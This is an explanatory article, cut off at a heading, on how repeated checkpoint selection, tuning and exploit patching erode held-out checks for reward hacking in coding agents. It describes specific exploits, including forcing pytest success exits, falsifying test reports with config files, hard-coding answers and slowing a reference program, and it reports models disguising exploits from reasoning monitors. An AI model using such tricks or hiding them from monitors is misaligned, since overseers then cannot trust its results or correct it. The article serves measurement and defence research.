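# Overfitting to held-out checks through checkpoint selection and repeated patching

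## What a held-out check is and how it loses independence

In machine learning, a held-out check is a test that developers keep out of a system's training and use to find out whether the training achieved what they wanted. They need one because many systems learn from a score that only approximates the goal. In reinforcement learning, a system, often called an agent, tries something, receives a score called the training reward, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the agent happens to find a way to earn reward without doing the intended task, training strengthens that behaviour as readily as it strengthens the intended behaviour. Researchers call such a shortcut an exploit, and the use of exploits reward hacking. To detect reward hacking, developers occasionally run a ground-truth check, a more trusted but more resource-intensive test of whether the intended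 outcome occurred. They keep this check out of training.

Each time a result from a held-out check changes what the developers do next, the resulting system depends a little more on that check. After enough of these changes, a good result on the check is weak evidence, even though the system never trained on it.

As a running example, suppose a company trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning. Each training task has a programming problem and a few visible tests, and the agent earns its reward if its program passes those tests. The company also keeps 500 hidden tasks that never appear in training. It runs the ordinary tests on the agent's program for each hidden task, and then a stricter test that loads the program by itself, outside the testing software, calls it on the same inputs and compares the answers. A program that passes the ordinary tests but fails the stricter one counts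 as an exploit. The result of the check is the share of the 500 tasks for which the agent wrote an exploit.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report a close counterpart to this example in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open-weight language models on 1,461 hard programming tasks and held out 163 others. Their ordinary evaluator used pytest, a Python testing tool that runs the agent's code and also loads files the agent supplies. A submission can therefore cheat by ending the test process with a success code before any failure is recorded, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or including a configuration file that rewrites failures as passes. A strict evaluator, which the researchers used only for auditing, blocks all three tricks. When the models' instructions described the tricks, the pass rate on the ordinary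 evaluator rose in every model while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero, so anyone watching only the training reward would have seen steady progress. Instructions that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

### The parts of a training run

Practitioners usually divide their data into three portions. The system learns directly from the training data. Development data, often called validation data, guide people's choices during development, so a score on them should not count as independent evidence. Test data are for the final estimate. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the textbook workflow, in which researchers use the test data only once. In practice, they reuse the same benchmarks for years and choose each experiment in response to the last. The company in the example intends its 500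 hidden tasks to be test data, but whether they remain so depends on what it does with the results.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Hu and colleagues saved and evaluated one every 25 steps over 500 steps, which gives 20 copies to compare. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose instead of leaving them to training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Early stopping means ending a run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, at the point where performance on data outside the training set stops improving. A patch is a change to the reward, the environment or the training data meant to remove a detected exploit. For instance, if the company finds its agent submitting configuration files that falsify the test report, it may change the grader to ignore such files.

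### Three routes from the check to the model

A check loses its independence most directly when it is used as a training signal. The company could subtract points from the agent's reward whenever the stricter test catches an exploit, or it could use a monitor, a model that rates how suspicious another model's behaviour is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests two kinds of monitor in training: probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and language models acting as judges. It compares them with training on the true labels and on artificially degraded versions of those labels. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a well-known hazard of training against a monitor, which is that optimisation changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect, creating a feedback loop. A monitor can also become part of training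 in less obvious ways than a penalty. *hacktrace* cites work by Parekh (2026) that uses a monitor's predictions to control how much flagged attempts contribute to the model's updates.

A check can also lose independence through selection, when the company keeps it out of the reward but uses it to choose a model. The company runs the check on all 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the fewest exploits, trains with five learning rates and keeps the model that does best on the check, or stops training when the exploit rate begins to climb. The hidden tasks don't contribute to any update of the model, but their results determine which model the company keeps.

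The last way a held-out check loses independence is through the changes researchers make in response to its results. For example, a researcher reads some of the flagged programs, notices that most of them end the test process early, patches that hole, retrains and runs the check again. A team may also drop a training method or rewrite the agent's instructions because of the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists stopping conditions, hyperparameter tuning and decisions by an analyst in the loop among the ways a model comes to depend on held-out data.

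Human choices based on a check's results carry information into a model, just as gradients do. (A gradient is the computed direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters.) Developers still tend to be wary of the training route and relaxed about the other two, because no gradient flows from the check in those. Picking one checkpoint out of 20 transmits up to about 4.3 bits, the base-two logarithm of 20. That is very little compared with a training run, but the choices add up, and each new version of the agent inherits the earlier ones. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the k-th model in a sequence built on earlier results can incorporate at least k − 1 bits about how its predecessors scored. Repeated selection with variation in between is itself a method of optimisation, which plant breeders have long used without gradients.

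Feedback from the test set is enough to create the dependence. Allouah and Duchi (2026) observe in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that it arises even when the test set stays hidden and no test example leaks into training.

### What a score on 500 tasks can establish

How much the loss of independence matters becomes clearer once one knows what independence buys. Suppose the company finishes its agent without any contact with the hidden tasks, then draws 500 tasks at random and runs the check, which flags 50 of them, or 10%. The true rate is the rate over all tasks of that kind. Each of the 500 results is an independent draw, since the agent was settled before anyone picked the tasks. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, then limits the chance of a large error:

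P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of cases and ε is the size of the error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 500 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 1000), or about 0.061. With 95% confidence, the true rate is within 6.1 percentage points of the measured one, so the company can say that its agent exploits no more than about 16% of such tasks. The bound is cautious because it assumes nothing about the true rate. For a rate near 10%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 2.6 points. The wider margin is the better starting point here because it extends easily to many models.

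Now suppose the company chooses 100 models before drawing the 500 tasks, then tests them all on those tasks. By the union bound, the chance that at least one score is badly off is at most the sum of the chances for each model. This multiplies the right-hand side above by the number of models, a step that *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) writes out in full. Bertran and colleagues state the same result as a margin of √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n) for M candidates fixed in advance, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With M = 100, δ = 0.05 and n = 500, the margin is about 9.1 points. That is only about 50% wider than the margin for one model, because M enters through a logarithm.

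The wider margin holds for all 100 models at once, so the company can pick whichever scored best and still rely on the margin, although the winner's score will tend to be too high within it. Dwork and colleagues treat this as the easy case because correcting for multiple tests is simple when the full list of candidates is known and independent of the held-out data. Choosing among the 20 checkpoints of a single run is the same kind of case, provided nobody consulted the hidden tasks before or during the run. The margin for those 20 checkpoints would be about 8.2 points.

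Neither figure is valid once later models depend on earlier results. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, describes a reader who correctly tunes on validation data, evaluates one finished model on the test set, and gets an unbiased estimate with a valid confidence interval. This result assumes that the reader chose the model without any contact with the test set, which is no longer true of a second model built after seeing the first one's score. In the coding agent example, the 500 results for the second model are no longer independent draws, because those 500 tasks influenced how the model was built. If the company kept a change because the flags fell from 57 to 43, the change may be a real improvement, or it may have no general effect and just happen to suit these tasks, since chance alone moves the count by about seven either way when the true rate is 10%.

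Counting the models the company tested does not justify the 9.1 points, because that count is too small. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains why with a tree. The first model is fixed, and its score on 500 tasks can take 501 values, from 0 flags to 500. Each value might have led the researchers to build a different second model. The list of models that could have been tested therefore has 502 entries after two rounds and more than 250,000 after three, though the company trained only two or three of them. A valid guarantee must cover the whole list, because which models the company trains depends on the hidden tasks. Using the size of the list in the same formula gives a margin of about 10 points after two rounds and about 24 after ten, compared with 7.7 for ten models fixed in advance.

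Even this assumes that the researchers see only the score. If they learn which of the 500 tasks the check flagged, the first round alone has 2^500 possible outcomes, and the formula gives a margin of about 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. Patching requires this kind of look at individual cases. The field of adaptive data analysis studies how to restore guarantees by limiting what each look reveals.

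These widths limit what anyone can guarantee in the worst case. The actual error after ten rounds of ordinary work may be far smaller than 24 points, and only experiments can determine how large it usually is.

### Sampling error and blind spots

The last few paragraphs concern only sampling error, the gap between a score on a finite set of cases and the score on all cases of that kind. Suppose the agent exploits 10% of all tasks like the hidden ones, and the check flags 43 of the 500, or 8.6%. The stricter test works correctly, but the company happened to draw 500 tasks on which the agent cheated a little less than usual. If the company then keeps choosing versions that produce few flags on these same tasks, the gap can grow. The remedy is to draw another 500 tasks of the same kind that played no part in earlier decisions, and the count should return to about 50. The only drawback is the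 number of tasks required. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates how many tasks it takes to draw a new test set at every step, and the total grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of steps. Holding the margin at 9.1 points through 100 successive models would take 50,000 tasks.

A blind spot is a kind of bad behaviour that a check cannot detect, however many cases it contains. The stricter test in the example calls the agent's program on the same inputs as the visible tests, so an agent that copies the expected answers into its program as a lookup table passes both, and the check counts the task as honestly solved. Fresh tasks do not help, because the same trick works on them. With 100,000 tasks, the company would get a very narrow margin of error around the wrong number. Hoeffding's bound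 does not account for this error, because it relates the score on some cases to the score on all cases under the same check, whether or not that check measures the right thing.

Hu and colleagues ran into this blind spot. Some of their models passed the strict evaluator at a rate above zero, but the researchers attribute those passes mainly to hard-coded answers rather than skill. They count a submission as an exploit only if its code contains one of the known tricks, it passes the ordinary evaluator and it fails the strict one. Passing one evaluator and failing the other would not be enough, because the strict evaluator may fail a submission for unrelated reasons. Requiring all three conditions makes false alarms rare, and all 400 flagged submissions that the researchers inspected were exploits. But inspecting flagged submissions cannot reveal the exploits that the criterion missed, and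 the criterion covers only the three tricks its designers already knew.

When a check misses some cheating, filtering training data with it can teach a model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test file. The researchers could compute the true answer exactly and compare it with the test result. They collected about 16,000 worked solutions from a stronger model and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, a common way of cleaning training data. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, and filtering more solutions with the same tests would have let through more solutions that cheated. After training on this set, several models that had not cheated before began to do so during reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with a cheating rate of 96%.

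Only a different sort of check can close a blind spot. For the lookup table, that could mean running each program on inputs the agent has never seen. *SpecBench* (2026) takes a similar approach. Coding agents can consult visible tests that cover each feature of a program separately, while a hidden suite combines the features as a real user would. A database program that handles each type of query in isolation, for example, must also handle queries that mix them. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Some exploits, however, leave no trace in the finished program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways in which coding agents obtain a pass without doing the work, such as looking up the original human fix in the project's history. The resulting program may be entirely correct, so no test of its output would flag it. To catch that, the company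 would have to examine how the agent arrived at its answer. It could try a monitor that reads the agent's stated reasoning, but in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their confirmed exploits in that reasoning.

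## Choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters by the check

When the company checks 20 checkpoints on the same 500 hidden tasks and releases the one with the lowest exploit rate, that score tends to understate the model's true exploit rate. A checkpoint can score lowest because it is better than the others or because these 500 tasks happened to suit it, and choosing the lowest score favours both. Statisticians call the resulting error the winner's curse.

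### How far off the best score is

Suppose that all 20 checkpoints are equally good and each cheats on 10% of all tasks. Each measured rate differs from 10% by a random error, whose typical size is the standard error, s. For 500 tasks, s = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. A single reading is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of 20 readings is almost always too low. If k equally good candidates have normally distributed errors with standard error s, the best score beats the true value on average by about

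s √(2 ln k)

The formula comes from bounding the average of the largest error. For any positive number t, e^(t × the largest error) is no bigger than the sum of e^(t × error) over all k candidates. With normal errors, each term in that sum averages e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (ln k)/t + ts²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/s, which gives the formula. The formula is therefore an upper limit, and it overstates the bias considerably when k is small. The table compares it with the exact average for independent normal errors, both in units of s, and shows the lowest exploit rate the company should expect to see when every checkpoint's true rate is 10%.

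| Equally good checkpoints | √(2 ln k) | Exact average | Expected lowest reading | Expected lowest reading, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 6.6% | 8.3% |

With 20 checkpoints, the company should expect the one it selects to have a measured cheating rate of about 7.5%, although that model actually cheats on 10% of tasks. If the company also tries five learning rates and saves 20 checkpoints from each run, it chooses among 100 candidates, and the expected measured rate of the selected checkpoint falls to about 6.6%, even though no model has improved.

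The last column allows for correlated errors. All the checkpoints face the same 500 tasks, and checkpoints from one run tend to behave alike, so if the sample contains unusually few tasks that invite cheating, all 20 readings come out low together. This shared error does not change how the checkpoints rank. When the correlation between errors is ρ, the part that differs between checkpoints has a standard error of s√(1 − ρ), and the bias shrinks by the same factor. At a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves and the expected lowest reading of 20 is about 8.7%. The shared error still typically moves all the readings up or down by about 1.2 points, and comparing the checkpoints with each other does not reveal it.

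Real checkpoints usually do differ, so selecting among them gives some real improvement. Suppose their true rates are spread around 10% with a standard deviation of 1.34 points, the same size as the standard error. With independent errors, the lowest of 20 readings would average about 6.5%, and the true rate of the checkpoint that produced it would average about 8.2%. Half of the apparent improvement is real because half of the variance in the readings comes from real differences.

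### Tuning on the test set

The bias can be quite small in ordinary supervised learning. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure it. They tried eight model architectures on each of the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the small one-dimensional signal benchmark MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. For each architecture and task, they repeated the following procedure 30 times. They drew a new split into training, validation and test data, trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between these two models' test accuracy. Both come from the same 30 models and the same split, so only the selection rule can cause a difference.

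The effect became statistically significant after about three configurations on MNIST-1D and the language tasks, and after about 13 on CIFAR-10. The model with the best test accuracy can never score below the model picked by the other rule on the test set, so the gap is always zero or positive, and significance means only that the two rules picked different models often enough. The gap was exactly zero in 48.3% of runs on CIFAR-10, 41.2% on MNIST-1D and between 12.9% and 25.8% on the language tasks, nearly always because both rules had picked the same model.

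The average gap was between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly between 0.5 and 2 points on the language tasks. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, it was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of test accuracy. That comparison is useful for judging a single result, but averaging over many runs reduces the noise without removing the selection bias.

The gaps are also smaller than the formula for equally good, independent candidates predicts. On the paraphrase task MRPC, a model with 85% accuracy on about 750 test cases has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the best of 30 such models should score about 2.7 points too high. The measured gaps were 1.0 to 1.6 points. Fregonara and colleagues explain that one configuration often beats the others on both validation and test data, so chance has little effect on which one is selected.

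When the researchers tuned every architecture on the test set, the order of the eight stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of neighbours swapped places. The top model stayed first on all five. This holds only when every model is tuned on the same data, since a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data. The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images that other researchers collected to replicate the original. The models picked by validation accuracy averaged 86.16% and those picked by test accuracy 86.12%, so the advantage from tuning on the test set disappeared on images not used to choose the models.

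These results may not carry over to the company's agent. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which doesn't use earlier results to choose the next configuration, and they warn that manual tuning or an adaptive search could overfit more. They tried only 30 configurations per search, although a follow-up with 100 on one architecture changed little. They also measured single searches, not the effect of a whole field reusing a benchmark for years. None of their models were trained on a reward, so none could learn to exploit one partway through training.

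The study does not cover rare failures either, which is a serious gap for a safety check. An accuracy of 94% on 11,000 images has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is small relative to the score. Suppose instead that the company's agent cheats on one task in 200. Each checkpoint then has about an 8% chance of showing no exploits on 500 tasks. If the company checks 20 equally bad checkpoints and their errors are independent, there is about an 82% chance that at least one shows no exploits. The company would choose that checkpoint, and its result would look like strong evidence to anyone who did not know about the other 19.

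### When the check cannot tell candidates apart

Scores for language-model agents contain another kind of noise, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that improve an agent without changing the underlying model. A language model proposes new instructions for the agent, the agent attempts some tasks with each version, and the method keeps the version that scores highest. The researchers generated 100 sets of instructions and ran each 16 times on each of ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A random set had an expected success rate of 49.2%, and keeping the strongest of the 100 for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%.

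They then calculated how the estimate would rise if all 100 sets were equally good, which they call the equal-quality null. The real curve finished a little over three points above it, so roughly nine of the 12.6 points would have appeared without any difference in quality. The remaining three points suggest that better instructions existed, but the usual selection methods could not find them. In a second experiment, with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the higher-scoring of two candidates was truly the better one 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Language models acting as judges did no better.

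Before concluding that the winning checkpoint is better than the rest, the company can test it against an equal-quality null by simulating 20 checkpoints that all share the average exploit rate and seeing how low the lowest reading tends to be. Luck alone would typically produce a winner at 7.5%, but would be unlikely to produce one at 4%.

Choosing hyperparameters this way is harder than choosing a checkpoint, because training twice with the same learning rate produces two different models. Zeng and colleagues separate the noise in repeated scores of one finished system, σ, from the variation in true quality between independent runs of the same method, τ. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs at least this many runs of each:

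N = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

Variation between training runs, τ, does not affect a comparison of two finished checkpoints. With σ at 1.34 points, telling a true exploit rate of 10% from one of 8% takes about seven separate sets of 500 tasks for each checkpoint. Detecting the same difference between two learning rates takes about 42 training runs for each if retraining alone moves the true rate by about 3 points. Few teams repeat their training or evaluation nearly this much. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six were averaged over more than one run.

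Noisy selection also favours exploits. A real improvement that helps on only a few tasks can be too small to distinguish from noise, but a trick that works on nearly every task makes a difference that even a poor check can detect. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains reported for methods of this kind on 12 benchmarks, and found that adding a single sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited the evaluation, for example by telling the agent to use the one answer format that the grader would credit. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. So if the company's check has a blind spot, selecting checkpoints with it will tend to favour those that exploit the blind spot.

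### Stopping before the exploits take over

In reinforcement learning, a later checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one even while the training reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this pattern, called overoptimisation, in 2022 for reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger, gold-standard one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they also showed the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. It also describes a similar decline that later researchers found in direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

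*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a case from real training in which the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for marking an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the training-style score on the same questions kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the trusted score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. Each peak is the highest of many readings, so part of each decline may be the winner's curse. That could account for some of the 3-point fall on the medical questions, but it is a less plausible explanation for the 17-point fall on the science questions.

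Developers can respond by monitoring the trusted score and stopping training when it falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that computing platforms running many training jobs stop a job after two consecutive drops in its trusted score and keep its best checkpoint. All of the paper's results come from a simulator with artificial training curves, in which 60% of the reinforcement-learning jobs peaked and then declined, and the other 40% kept improving. The rule caught 99% of the declining jobs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every job at a fixed point stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones, and a rule based only on training loss missed more than half of the declining jobs.

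The rule performs worse as the scores get noisier. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 89% of the declining jobs and stopped 7% of the healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 70% and stopped 14%. The simulated declines were between 0.10 and 0.30, so in most of these tests the signal was large compared with the noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is replaying the rule on real training records.

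The simulated healthy jobs also improve throughout, whereas a real run may level off. Suppose the company's agent has a true exploit rate of 10% at all 20 checkpoints. Any three readings in a row have roughly a one-in-six chance of being in rising order, and a run contains 18 such triples. Chance alone would therefore trigger the rule at some point in more than nine runs out of ten. Scoring every checkpoint on the same tasks doesn't prevent this, because the shared error moves all the readings together. The company should instead require a rise that is large compared with the noise. The difference between two independent readings on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a rise of less than about 4 points is weak evidence that the agent has got worse.

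Another option is to decide when to stop training using a signal that does not depend on the trusted check. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. They found that answers which exploit this reward model lie far, in its internal representation, from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They measure each answer's distance from those earlier answers, adjusted for how spread out the earlier answers are, and flag the answer if a distance that large would be very unlikely by chance. The share of flagged answers indicates how severe the exploitation is, and a team can stop training when it rises.

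Unlike EvalStop, this method comes from work on real language models. It also doesn't use the trusted check, so the company could save that check for the final decision. However, the researchers used GPT-4 to identify exploits, so their evidence that outliers are exploits depends on what GPT-4 can recognise. They also propose a training penalty for answers far from the earlier group. If a team adopts the penalty and then uses the same distances to decide when to stop, it is relying on a signal that its model was trained against.

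### Research agents that choose their own final model

AI research agents are language-model systems that write and run machine-learning experiments, and they must constantly choose among candidates. Much of the evidence about their choices comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past competitions from the website Kaggle and earn a medal if their entry would have ranked high enough. An agent tries many solutions, scores them on validation data and submits one. Since the benchmark's operators have the test answers, researchers can later calculate how the agent would have done with the solution that had the best test score.

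*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing solutions by test score would have raised the share of its agents' attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Many of the same researchers then tried to close this gap. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents never score their own work. The system splits the labelled data once, with 80% for the agents to train on, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final solution. The agents cannot see the labels in either 10% portion and receive only a score on the search portion.

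The researchers report results as a percentile rank, which is an agent's position among the competition's entrants on a scale where 100 is first place. With this system, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, the average stayed at about 57. The gap between the submitted solution and the one with the best test score was about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours.

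Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the problem with earlier agents was noisy evaluation rather than overfitting to their validation data. A lucky split could mislead those agents, as could a bug that gave a perfect score regardless of the data. With a fixed split, choosing the final solution on the search portion did nearly as well as choosing it on the untouched portion, and test performance kept improving throughout the search. These results support their explanation for searches of this length, although they say true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

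*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Of 450 attempts, 330 produced a medal-winning solution at some point, and the agents' own final choice kept 311 of those medals, a loss in about 4% of all attempts. A final review of the saved solutions raised the number kept to 319, which cut the loss to about 2.4%. In one case, a second model had replaced a gold-medal solution that scored 0.848 with one that scored 0.254, and the review restored the original.

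All these comparisons overstate what the agents lose by choosing on validation data, because the ideal they use is the best of many test scores. Some solutions get the best test score by luck, and an agent that judged true quality perfectly would not have picked them. The 4-point gap in AIRA2 therefore includes this luck, known as the winner's curse, as well as bad choices, and the researchers do not separate the two. For the same reason, a solution chosen with test feedback should not count as an ordinary result. The official MLE-bench leaderboard leaves out submissions that used such feedback, and *Pro² Agent* (2026), which reports medals in 76% of tasks after 48 hours, does the same in its comparison.

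### A procedure for the company

The company can avoid most of the bias by comparing checkpoints and learning rates on a development set, as often as it likes, and then scoring the one model it has chosen on tasks that played no part in any earlier decision. If it has only 500 tasks, it has to split them, which makes its choice of model slightly worse on average. In the earlier example, where the true rates vary by 1.34 points, choosing among 20 checkpoints on 250 tasks instead of 500 leads on average to a model with a true rate of about 8.5% rather than 8.2%. The remaining 250 tasks then measure that model's rate to within about 3.5 points either way. Losing about a third of a point of quality seems worthwhile to remove most of the bias from the estimate.

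The company should score only the chosen model on the new tasks. If the company is disappointed by the result and tries the second-best model on the same tasks, those tasks become another selection set. It should also report how many candidates it compared, including those it abandoned, and what rule it used to choose. Readers can use the number of candidates to estimate how much of the development score is luck. For example, the company could report that it compared 100 models on 500 development tasks, and that the chosen model exploited 33 of those tasks (6.6%) and 49 of 500 new tasks (9.8%).

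## Choosing which exploits to patch by the check

An agent that exploits nearly 10% of new tasks is probably not fit for release, and choosing another checkpoint will not help much if all the checkpoints cheat at about the same rate. The company will want to patch the exploits the check finds, retrain the agent and run the check again. This loop takes more information from the check than choosing a checkpoint does, because the team uses the details of each flagged case as well as the total number.

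### How the loop works

Suppose the check flags the agent's programs for 50 of the 500 hidden tasks. Of these programs, 35 end the test process early and 15 include a configuration file that falsifies the test report. The team changes the grader so that an early exit counts as a failure, then trains the agent again from the start. The check now flags 22 programs, all with configuration files. The team makes the grader ignore any configuration file the agent supplies and trains again, and this time the check flags nothing.

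The agent has evidently stopped using both exploits, but it may still not be solving the tasks. Each patch stops one exploit from earning the reward, but the others still work. On a task that the agent can't solve, it can earn the reward only through another exploit. One of these is the lookup table, which the check never flags, so the team has no reason to patch it. Over several rounds, the loop removes the exploits that the check can detect and leaves the rest.

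Reusing the same 500 tasks adds the selection bias described in the previous section, but the loop would leave the lookup table in place even with unlimited tasks.

### What patching loops leave behind

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) write that people usually respond to reward hacking by removing the offending result, patching that one test and moving on. To see how many holes this leaves, they gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass each task's tests without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the tests' code. Many tasks had several unrelated holes, so fixing one would leave the others open. For example, one task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models could pass it by building empty software packages with the right names,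 by starting a dummy process that looked like the display, or by replacing the command that lists resolutions with a script that prints the expected text.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the loop with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the tests without solving the task, a fixer rewrites the tests to block the trick, and a solver attempts the task honestly so that the system can reject any patch that blocks real solutions. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds. The hacker and fixer used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then tested the patches against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that had played no part in the loop. Its success rate as an attacker fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks that share the same testing code, and from 39% to 17% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench. When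 the researchers also described publicly reported exploits to the attacker, its success rate on Terminal Bench fell only from 50% to 39%.

So a loop that stops when its own hacker finds no more exploits can leave some for a different attacker to find, although some of the Terminal Bench tasks may have stopped because they used up their ten rounds. What an attacker can read also affects which exploits it finds. On one KernelBench task, the score was the ratio of a reference program's running time to the agent's. A hacker that could read the testing code slowed the reference program down and got a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Hackers with this access found the exploit twice, while none of the 49 attempts without access found it, so a team that relied on those attempts would have missed it.

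*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar loop with an added judge, which decides whether a high-scoring attempt was a hack or an honest solution and sends only the attempts it judges to be hacks to the fixer. This keeps the fixer from blocking honest solutions, but a hack that the judge mistakes for an honest solution never leads to a patch.

Developers use such loops on large models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes repeated rounds of attack and cleanup before training, with a hacking agent as the attacker. During training, the developers kept auditing the model's attempts, since it might find shortcuts the agent had missed, and used the findings to repair the environments further. A grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout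 training, but this figure counts only hacks that the developers' own tools recognised. Those tools also guided the repairs and the reward, so the figure gives little information about other kinds of hacks.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when patching and training alternate many times. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, modelled on areas such as finance and immigration, and trained a model to propose strategies that score well under them. After each training iteration, the system wrote a new rule against every successful loophole, added it to the model's instructions and gave zero reward to later strategies that broke it. For 32 of the rule sets, the researchers started from real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61% of these loopholes, compared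 with 43% for a version that read the same kind of growing list of rules but did not update its weights. The patches often closed shallow exploits without removing the underlying mechanism, and they pushed the model towards subtler loopholes, so the process never settled. This pressure may be weaker in the company's case because a coding agent does not usually read a description of each patch, though it still learns which tricks no longer earn reward.

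### Selecting with a test and training on it

Patching uses a check's results without putting the check into the reward. Comparing two simpler ways of using a check helps show how much protection this gives. A team can penalise a model during training whenever it fails the check, or it can leave training alone and discard any finished model that fails. In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that these two methods have very different effects, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on using imperfect checks in training, discusses his point.

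In MacDermott's example, a team has a list of training ideas, of which only 10% produce an aligned model, meaning one that really does behave as its developers intend. The team also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model which passes is aligned, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of aligned after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

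The odds before the test are 1 to 9. The ratio on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If the team trains a model using a randomly chosen idea, and repeats this until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The number of models discarded along the way doesn't matter, provided that each new model is an independent draw.

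The other strategy penalises models during training for failing the test. MacDermott supposes that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is another with almost the same parameters that is also misaligned but passes. Training can then avoid the penalty through a small parameter change that leaves the model misaligned. Nearly every model now passes, aligned or not, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and a pass leaves the odds of alignment at 1 to 9, a probability of about 10%. MacDermott calls this answer only probable because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the course of training.

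He illustrates the difference with a donor who wants to give a fortune to someone who speaks French. If the donor stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If the donor first puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, anyone can look up the translation before arriving.

### Limits of the argument, and the replies

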